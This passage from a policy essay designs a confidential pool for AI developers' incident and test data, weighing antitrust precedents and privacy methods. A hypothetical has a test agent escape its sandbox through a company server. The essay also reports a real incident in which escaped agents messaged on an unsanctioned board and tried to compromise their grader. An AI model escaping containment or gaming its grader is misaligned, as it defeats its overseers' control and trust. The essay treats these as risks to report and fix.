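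1. Each firm privately sends each of the others a random number below 1,000. Ash sends 317 to Birch and 820 to Cedar. Birch sends 645 to Ash and 58 to Cedar. Cedar sends 204 to Ash and 913 to Birch.
2. Each firm takes its own count, adds the numbers it received and subtracts the numbers it sent. If the result is below zero it adds 1,000, and if it is 1,000 or more it subtracts 1,000. Ash gets 752, Birch 539 and Cedar 770, and they publish these.
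3. Anyone can add the three published numbers to get 2,061 and drop the thousands, which leaves 61.

The method works because the firms add each random number once and subtract it once. No one can learn anything about Ash's 40 from its 752, because other random numbers could have turned the 40 into any number from 0 to 999.

Abbe and his co-authors proved that firms which follow the steps and do not collude learn nothing from them except the total. They illustrated the method with the real-estate loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010, and wrote that outsiders could not "reverse-engineer" the results to learn about any one bank. That is true of the scrambled numbers, but the method does not make the total any less revealing. Birch can still subtract 12 from 61, and Ash and Birch together can still find Cedar's 9.

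Secure computation would have hidden each processor's data from Agri Stats's account managers, but processors could still have identified their competitors in the reports if the reports had stayed as detailed as they were.

Hiding the data from the operator also makes errors harder to catch, because the operator cannot audit the data as Agri Stats did. Abbe and his colleagues accept that a firm could lie. They rely on inspections and penalties, and argue that firms have little reason to lie about a number nobody will see.

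### MIT's trial with seven companies

The best-known trial with company data is MIT's SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement) project. Companies rarely share details of cyberattacks because they fear for their reputations and don't want competitors to learn about their defences. According to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, seven large companies, averaging 50,000 employees and $24 billion in revenue, contributed encrypted data on 50 security incidents. The system computed the results without decrypting the data, and decrypting the results required every company's secret key.

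The companies learned which failures had cost the group the most. Three kinds had each caused more than $1 million in losses: failing to stop malicious software, letting traffic through unauthorised network ports, and keeping poor logs of security events. All seven companies said they already blocked unauthorised ports, but the pooled losses showed that this defence was failing at some of them. No company could easily have seen this pattern in its own few incidents.

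*Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022), a paper that proposes a rival system, points out that SCRAM could only count and add, and that in the trial people had to enter the data by hand on disconnected computers and one company formatted its data wrongly.

Magrefty's 2024 MIT thesis, *Advancing SCRAM*, treated the published results as a set of equations and used linear programming, which finds the highest and lowest values that fit a set of constraints, to work out what they implied about each company. It found that the results revealed sensitive information about individual participants. Birch did much the same by combining the total with the median and standard deviation. The encryption had worked as intended, but it did not limit what the published results revealed.

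Magrefty also concluded that existing privacy methods were inadequate for small groups, and proposed two of his own. One replaces a number with yes-or-no questions that each firm answers partly at random. In the simplest form, each developer is asked whether it had more than ten incidents and tosses a coin. On heads it tells the truth. On tails it tosses again and answers yes for heads and no for tails, so a yes doesn't prove that it had more than ten incidents. But if two of five developers had more than ten, the estimate of that number would typically be off by about two. Magrefty's versions are meant to lose less accuracy. His other method groups similar values and reports on each group, which is harder when one firm's value is as unusual as Ash's.

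Adding participants is the more reliable way to keep a pooled figure from revealing individual firms' data. Taylor Reynolds, one of SCRAM's developers, said that data from 70 or 80 companies would let the team estimate in dollars the risk that a particular defence would fail. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner 2024), a presentation to students, describes a later MIT study of city governments that used SCRAM on 84 responses. The study scored backups at 80 out of 100 and plans for responding to incidents at 28. A pool of frontier AI developers may never be that large, because there are far more city governments than companies building such models.

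### When the data is a written report

Removing a company's name hides the source of a number much better than it hides the source of a written description, such as the reports of flaws that the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange. Reynolds said in Dark Reading's *Multiparty Encryption Allows Companies to Solve Security-Data Conundrum* that the details of a single incident could be enough to identify a participant.

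Software can now do some of the work of identifying anonymous sources. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. From a set covering 125 scientists, the agents tried 33 interviews that discussed the scientists' past research. They named 11 people, and the researchers judged 9 correct but could not fully confirm them. In a second test, the agents identified 226 of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News from their posts, with direct identifiers removed. All 338 had linked their real names to their accounts, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay hidden. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

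Those agents were searching the whole internet, while a member of a six-firm pool that receives an unsigned report has only five possible authors to consider. Its engineers could probably often identify the right one without AI help.

Rewriting a report can disguise its style, but its content may still identify the firm that submitted it. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that identifies who wrote a news article by its style. Rewriting the articles using the agent's own reasoning made the writers harder to identify while keeping the meaning. Suppose, though, that a report says a model's voice mode began giving out private phone numbers two days after its launch in April. If only one member launched a voice mode in April, everyone knows whose it was. The aggregator could remove the date and the words "voice mode",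 but then the other members would not know which of their own products to check.

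## A design for pooling AI incident and evaluation data

If an aggregator edits a written report enough to hide which developer sent it, it may cut the information other developers need. A safety pool has to weigh anonymity against usefulness separately for each kind of data. The cases against Agri Stats, RealPage and the airlines can guide those decisions because they show which facts let rivals coordinate on prices or output. Details of a jailbreak would seldom help rivals do that, but a release date easily could.

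No court or agency has ruled on a pool like the one described here. Parts of the design come from several proposals for AI incident reporting that researchers and industry groups published in 2025 and 2026. Other parts are inferred from cases about chicken, rent and air fares, and are labeled as inferences.

### Purpose and charter

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven dimensions of a reporting system, beginning with its policy goal. The goal determines how much a report has to contain. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares official and academic reporting frameworks and finds no agreement on whether a report should explain an incident's cause or just flag the incident for others to investigate.

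A pool of competitors is safer if its goal is limited to helping developers find and fix flaws through which their models could cause serious harm. For that, developers need to know what caused a rival's accident, but not who the rival's customers are or what it spent on repairs. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement already limits recipients to nine uses of shared information, such as detecting threats and improving safeguards, and a new pool could adopt that list.

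Two further clauses are inferences. One would bar anyone from submitting or discussing prices, costs, customers, release dates or computing budgets at the pool's meetings. The other would leave each developer to decide for itself how to respond to a warning. The linseed oil makers of the 1920s faced financial penalties if they departed from their filed prices, and Toys "R" Us threatened manufacturers that kept selling to the warehouse clubs. The operator should therefore be able to expel a member for leaking or misusing data, but never for releasing a model or serving a customer that others have turned away. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* similarly advises companies, in general terms, to define the project narrowly, keep decisions independent and check whether the project shuts anyone out.

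A single written agreement would let the members notify the federal agencies and so limit any damages to actual losses. The members could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the Department relaunched that programme on July 8, 2026 with an "open invitation" to companies. Four weeks later, it withdrew a letter it had sent to Institutional Shareholder Services in 1987. A pool should ask for a letter, but its rules need to be defensible without one.

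### Who runs it

The Frontier Model Forum's members pay its fees and sit on its board. Paying customers can have considerable influence over an aggregator. At least one Agri Stats customer threatened to drop reports if the company stopped listing the participants.

A regulator has a different problem, because developers hesitate to tell it about their mistakes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes aviation's solution, in which NASA collects confidential reports of safety incidents on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes identities before anyone else sees a report and gives the person who filed it proof of filing, according to TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines*, a commentary on AI reporting. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, argues that reporting works only when airlines, regulators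 and accident investigators are separate institutions, because otherwise airlines suppress reports or regulators politicise them.

*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo by the advocacy group ARI, proposed that NIST, the US standards agency, host a confidential database. NIST was a sensible choice in January 2025 because it does not regulate and already runs the National Vulnerability Database of software flaws. But NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which put export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, so a developer might now doubt that a report to NIST would stay within NIST.

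Industry has also proposed an operator. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, which includes more than 100 technology companies and other organisations, published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes it as a way for organisations to learn confidentially from AI security incidents. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the foundation promised to run it "neutrally", free of any one vendor's control. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped draft it, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance.

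An independent non-profit seems to fit best, without a regulator's powers and with a board not made up entirely of contributors. The board might have nine seats, with two for large developers, two for smaller developers, two for business customers, and three for people with no stake in the industry. No developer would pay more than a tenth of the budget, so the pool could survive any one of them leaving, and public grants or foundations would cover the rest. These numbers are inferences. Even with the cap, six large developers paying a tenth each would supply 60 percent of the budget, and the pool would struggle if they all left together.

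### What contributors send

Agri Stats copied data directly from its subscribers' ledgers, which gave it far more than a report on chicken farming needed. A safety pool should instead accept only a completed form. In the European Commission's template, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, the initial report covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, and the final report gives the definite cause. That suits a pool meant to give early warnings. Many organisations already run reporting forms. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI flaws, audited several, including the AI Incident Database, which gathers cases from the news, and OpenAI's form for its users. Developers should be able to reuse their answers to these forms when they report to the pool.

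Reports of accidents involving agents need more detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) calls for logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and information about the tools it could use. The SAFE draft, according to TinyFish, lists nine kinds of evidence that a company must preserve after an incident, including prompts, the agent's permissions and any human approvals. Because the logs may contain customers' messages or reveal features of an unreleased product, the developer should keep them and submit only the extract that others need to reproduce the flaw. If the pool's operator doubts the developer's account, an independent investigator could read the rest on the developer's premises. This division is an inference, meant to stop the pool becoming a copy of everybody's records.

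The pool should also take near misses. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. California's covers some events before harm occurs, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises a catastrophic risk, and New York has adopted the same definition. Wei and Heim's definition of an incident includes events that could have caused harm. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for recording near misses in AI.

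Most proposals would require companies to report only some incidents. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a plan that would require companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and make reporting near misses voluntary. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) calls for a legal duty to report national security threats from AI systems already in use. A voluntary pool would leave these duties in place and collect information they don't cover. Reporting a near miss to the pool would not replace a legally required report or trigger a duty to file one.

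Customers, researchers and employees should be able to submit reports on the same form as contributors. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many risks appear only once people use a model, the same reason medicine has long collected reports of side effects. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could send false reports to distract whoever reads them, and that AI agents will get better at writing convincing ones. The operator therefore has to check each report before passing it on, as the government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse does with software flaws.

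### Who sees the raw reports

Agri Stats's account managers advised several competitors, and one manager told Cargill how its turkey prices compared with a rival's. The following rules for the pool are inferences from that history. A small team reads the raw reports, and its members do not advise contributors on any subject. If a developer asks a question about a warning, everyone who received the warning gets the answer. No team member handles two developers' cases in the same period.

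The team should also delete each working attack once the affected developers have fixed the flaw. A store of working jailbreaks would attract thieves, and a theft would harm far more people than the original incident did.

### What comes out

The table gives each kind of data its own treatment.

| Data | Treatment | Who gets it, and when | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack techniques | Check, remove the source, send with a test | Every qualified recipient at once, within days | Delay helps attackers, and the technique reveals no prices or plans | Forum practice; equal timing is an inference |
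| Incident narratives | Rewrite as cause and remedy | Recipients within days; a public version within 30 days | A full story can identify a firm or an unreleased product | SAFE's publishing deadline; the rewriting rule is an inference |
| Incident counts | One total, with no medians or breakdowns | Everyone, once a year | Extra figures let the second-largest firm work out the largest firm's count | Inference from statistical rules |
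| Test results on released models | Publish by name | Everyone, at once | The product is on sale and buyers can test it themselves | Inference from the flooring case |
| Test results on unreleased models | Never combine or circulate | The developer concerned and its tester | Scores reveal progress and coming launches | Inference from the RealPage decree and Danish concrete |
| Fixes | Publish unless the fix reveals the attack | Everyone, or the recipients of the warning | Each firm can repair its own product without learning a rival's plans | Forum guidance and the 2014 cybersecurity statement |
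| Release plans | Refuse, and delete if received | Nobody | The airlines bargained over fares by filing future dates | Inference from the airline decree |
| Computing budgets | Refuse, and delete if received | Nobody | They predict a rival's output, as the count of breeding chicks did | Inference from the Agri Stats case |

The operator should publish only the total for incident counts. In the earlier example of five developers, Birch could estimate Ash's count only roughly from the total, but could work out every developer's count once the median and standard deviation were added.

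A rule that no firm may supply more than 25 percent of the data would block publication of even the total, since Ash supplies 62 percent. That rule was meant to protect price and wage data, and an incident count does not help Birch predict what Ash will charge. The weaker p-percent rule, with p set at 25, seems enough here, and the total passes it. Ash would still have to agree in advance that rivals could roughly estimate its record, because the estimate could embarrass it.

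Raw counts can also mislead. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that a higher count may mean a system is more harmful or just more widely used. If Ash has 800 million users and Elm has 5 million, Ash's 40 incidents come to 5 per 100 million users and Elm's single incident to 20, although one incident is too few to judge Elm by. But publishing these rates would let anyone who knew Ash's incident count work out that it had 800 million users. Elm can calculate its own rate privately, and the pool should not collect each firm's user numbers.

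Sidhu and colleagues also raise the problem of when to count repeated failures as one incident. If one jailbreak works on 10,000 accounts in a week, the total could rise by 1 or by 10,000. Counting one incident per cause fits a pool meant to fix causes, and the final report can include the number of people affected.

### Who audits it

RealPage's monitor will leave before the company's decree ends, so nobody may be checking the software in the last years. Two rules for the pool can be inferred from the decree. First, the pool should have an auditor for as long as it exists, chosen by the board members who have no stake in the industry. Second, a lawyer trained in antitrust should attend every meeting between competing developers, as the RealPage decree requires.

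Each year the auditor would try to identify who had sent the pool's anonymous warnings, much as Tyson identified the sources of anonymous data at its "naming" meetings. The auditor would use public information and AI agents. Searches of that kind cost a few dollars each in the experiment by Lermen and colleagues. If six developers had sent thirty warnings between them, random guessing would get about five right, so twenty correct answers would show that the editing had failed.

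Checking how recipients use what they learn is harder. Each company could limit access to named security and safety staff, exclude sales staff and product planners, and log who opens a warning. The auditor could inspect the logs but could not monitor what researchers tell colleagues in conversation. Refusing to accept release plans and budgets protects competition better than any log, because recipients cannot misuse data they never receive.

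### An agent leaves its test environment

Birch's engineers find that an agent has left the closed system where they were testing it. The system blocked the open internet but let agents fetch software from a company server, which could pass requests to the outside. The agent used that server to reach another company's website. The case then moves through the pool.

1. On Monday, Birch cuts the connection and tells the website's owner. The SAFE draft allows 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.
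2. On Tuesday, Birch sends in the first form, with the route the agent took, the likely cause and a list of what it does not know yet. SAFE would allow four business days.
3. On Wednesday, the operator's engineers reproduce the escape on a dummy system. They write a test that shows whether another developer's system has the same weakness.
4. On Thursday, every qualified recipient gets the test and a suggested repair at the same moment.
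5. Within 30 days, the operator publishes a plain account of the weakness, without the working method.

Cedar runs the test on Friday, finds the same weakness and closes it. It never learns who sent the warning, which model was running or what Birch was testing. Cedar decides for itself whether to suspend its own tests in the meantime.

The real accident in July shows how much a warning can leave out. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped, roughly 95 percent of them running an internal research model. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board and tried to compromise the system grading them. These details would have narrowed the source to very few companies, and rivals would have learned something about the unreleased model's development from the share of agents running it. Another developer checking its own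 test system mainly needed to know how the agents got out.

Because only a few companies could have written the report, Birch's rivals may guess that it came from Birch, however carefully it is edited. They would learn that Birch had an accident, which might embarrass it but would not help them set a price. Birch also has to send any reports the law requires. For example, if the agent had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the EU rules for high-risk systems would give Birch only two days to report it.

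The design sends out attack techniques at once and delays only yearly counts. The decrees favour old data because fresh figures help rivals punish a price cut, but delaying an attack technique would not protect price competition and would give attackers more time to use it. The Justice Department has also written that limits on private data depend on the industry and the facts. No agency has confirmed that it would accept this distinction between counts and techniques.

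Access is harder to reconcile with safety. The Agri Stats decree lets anyone in the United States buy most of the company's reports, but sending everyone a working escape method would also give it to attackers. A published test for recipients could replace open access, though this is an inference. A company qualifies if the flaw could affect a system it builds or runs, if it can store the warning safely, and if it signs the agreement on use. Its size and its relations with the other members do not count. The operator must explain any refusal in writing, and an outsider hears appeals.

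Secrecy should also expire. When the operator withholds material from the public, it would record the danger of releasing it, and after six months it would have to publish the material or explain in writing why the danger persists. CircleID's *Safe for whom*, a pilot's commentary on SAFE, warns against treating reputational damage and commercial inconvenience as threats to public safety. NASA keeps individual aviation reports confidential, but every pilot can read its database and bulletins. AI users should likewise be able to read the lessons from a developer's accident, even if they can never see the jailbreak itself.

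### Scores for five unreleased models

Suppose the same five developers test how well their unreleased models can break into computer networks. The scores run from 0 to 100, and under a published standard, a model that scores above 60 needs extra safeguards. Ash scores 71, Birch 68, Cedar 52, Dogwood 40 and Elm 22. The developers propose that the operator send everyone the average, 50.6.

Birch multiplies the average by five and subtracts its own score, which leaves a total of 185 for the other four. From their public models it guesses that Cedar is between 50 and 54, Dogwood between 38 and 42 and Elm between 20 and 24. Ash's model must then score between 65 and 77. Ash's best public model scores 50, so Birch now knows that its main rival is about to make a large jump.

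Updating the average reveals more. If the operator's previous average was 46.4, based on Ash's old score of 50, and only Ash's score changes, the new average is 4.2 points higher and everyone can calculate that one developer gained 21 points. If developers usually submit scores about three months before a launch, everyone can also estimate roughly when the new product will arrive.

Cedar might respond by rushing out a model that it has not finished testing, in which case the pool would have made the industry less safe. In another month, Ash might see that the average had hardly moved, conclude that nobody was catching up, and delay its model to earn more from the old one. The pool would then have made the industry less competitive. Joe Sanderson reasoned in much the same way about expanding his chicken business.

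Adding enough random noise to protect individual scores would make the average too inaccurate to be useful. One developer's score could change the average by as much as 20 points, so strong protection (ε = 1) needs noise with a standard deviation of about 28. The published figure would then miss the true average by 14 points or more half the time. A simple count of models above 60 also fails, because the count is two and Birch, which knows that it is one of them, can guess that the other is Ash.

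The operator should decline the proposal. Each developer can run the common test itself or give a tester, such as the government's CAISI, access to its model. The tester tells Ash that its model scored 71 against a standard of 60, but nothing about Birch. Ash can then add safeguards without knowing anyone else's score. If the tester finds a prompt that gets past those safeguards, Ash can send it to the pool as an attack technique, and the pool distributes it like any other. Once the models are on sale, and buyers can use the scores, the pool can publish them all by name.

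The drawback is that if two developers passed the danger line in the same quarter, outsiders would learn of it too late, and that might be the most important fact in the data. A government tester would know, and could brief officials who have the power to act. The tester's staff would then hold several rivals' secrets, so the rule against one person handling two developers' cases matters even more for them than for the pool's staff.

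### Advice that amounts to a release date

If the operator discovers that no known safeguard stops a certain attack on models that score above 60, it should say so. Ash and Birch will both see a reason to postpone their launches, but they may choose differently. Ash might limit its model to trusted customers, while Birch might wait for a better safeguard.

If the operator adds that developers should wait until June, it gives competitors a common date. The airlines used proposed dates to organise fare increases, and a common date could help developers organise a delay even if the operator means well. Telling Ash that Birch has already postponed would be worse. Lawfare quotes an Anthropic essay saying that the company expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". A pool that checked the other developers' decisions and passed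 them on would supply that assurance, much as Apple's Eddy Cue did when he told publishers which others had signed.

Felstead describes a scheme in which developers notify one another when a model fails a safety threshold and then all pause. He thinks it could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could easily treat it as a restriction of output. The pool should take no part in the notices or the pause. If officials decide that a joint pause is worth its drawbacks, they can order one under whatever law allows it or approve an agreement under the Defense Production Act. The pool can give them the evidence.

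By inference, the operator's messages may describe a flaw, the evidence for it and ways to repair it, but may not contain a date, a limit on computing power, a customer to avoid or another developer's decision. The operator could tell developers to disconnect a vulnerable server until they have repaired it, because each developer's repair depends only on its own work.

Some cases will still raise antitrust questions. If only one safeguard works and it takes three months to install, even a purely factual warning will lead several developers to release at about the same time. Their reasons would not depend on what the others did, so a plaintiff would have little evidence of an agreement. The operator can strengthen this defense by also publishing the finding to customers, provided it leaves out details of the attack.

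### Could the leading developers take it over?

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large developers' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A panelist in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November survey pointed to a long history of industry groups setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, as steel makers did when they kept plastic conduit out of an electrical code. A pool's largest members could similarly use it to write rules for everyone else.

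The main protection is to keep the pool from writing rules. It would not certify models, set compulsory tests or approve releases, and the standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning should not run it. Otherwise, the people who decide what a challenger must prove could also read about its failures. The case for this separation is an inference, though aviation similarly separates its regulator from its investigator.

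The board seats and funding cap help less than they appear to. Few engineers can reproduce a flaw in a frontier model, and many of those who can will have worked for the leading developers or will hope to. Requiring staff to wait a year before moving between the pool and a developer would reduce this conflict of interest but not remove it. The leading developers also choose which of their own accidents to report, so even a neutral board could not publish the ones they withhold.

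### Would it leave out small firms?

Just Security notes that neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, while SAFE has more than 100 backers but lacks the two developers whose agents caused the summer's best-known accidents. Each group therefore misses warnings the other could give it.

Under the design, a company can receive warnings without contributing any, just as restaurants may now buy Agri Stats's reports without supplying data. This can protect large developers too, though they may call it free-riding, because a flaw in a small company's system can harm a large one, and an agent that escapes from any developer may attack somebody else's servers. A fee of 0.001 percent of revenue would be $200,000 for a company with $20 billion in revenue and $100 for one with $10 million. The operator could set fees by broad revenue bands so that it never needs anyone's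 exact revenue. A start-up that cannot afford secure storage could run the operator's test remotely instead of keeping a copy.

### Would developers report enough?

Companies have weak incentives to contribute to a pool. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and attributes this partly to uncertainty about what the law covers. Companies that stay silent when a law requires some reports may share even less with a voluntary pool. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) notes that SAFE has no formal legal protection for companies that disclose damaging details. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share, but his company helped write the proposal.

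Developers would disclose less to the pool than to a regulator, which should make them more willing to contribute. They would report the route an agent took, without a public confession. Confidentiality reduces embarrassment, and each contributor gets back a checked description of its own problem, which may include a repair it had not thought of. Even a small number of reports can be useful. MIT's SCRAM trial exposed a failing defence with only 50 incidents, and one good report of an escape could let every other developer close the same hole.

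The confidential reports would still be a poor measure of how dangerous AI is, because a low count could mean either that few incidents occurred or that companies didn't report them. The operator could check for underreporting by comparing its files with incidents made public by the press, courts or regulators, though this proposal isn't based on a particular case. If ten incidents at participating companies became public in a year and the pool had already received reports of four, it would be catching at most about 40 percent, since it may also be missing incidents that nobody discovers. The charter should require the operator to publish this figure every year, and should expire after three years unless the board votes to renew it. A persistently low figure would be evidence for giving the job to a body that can compel reports.
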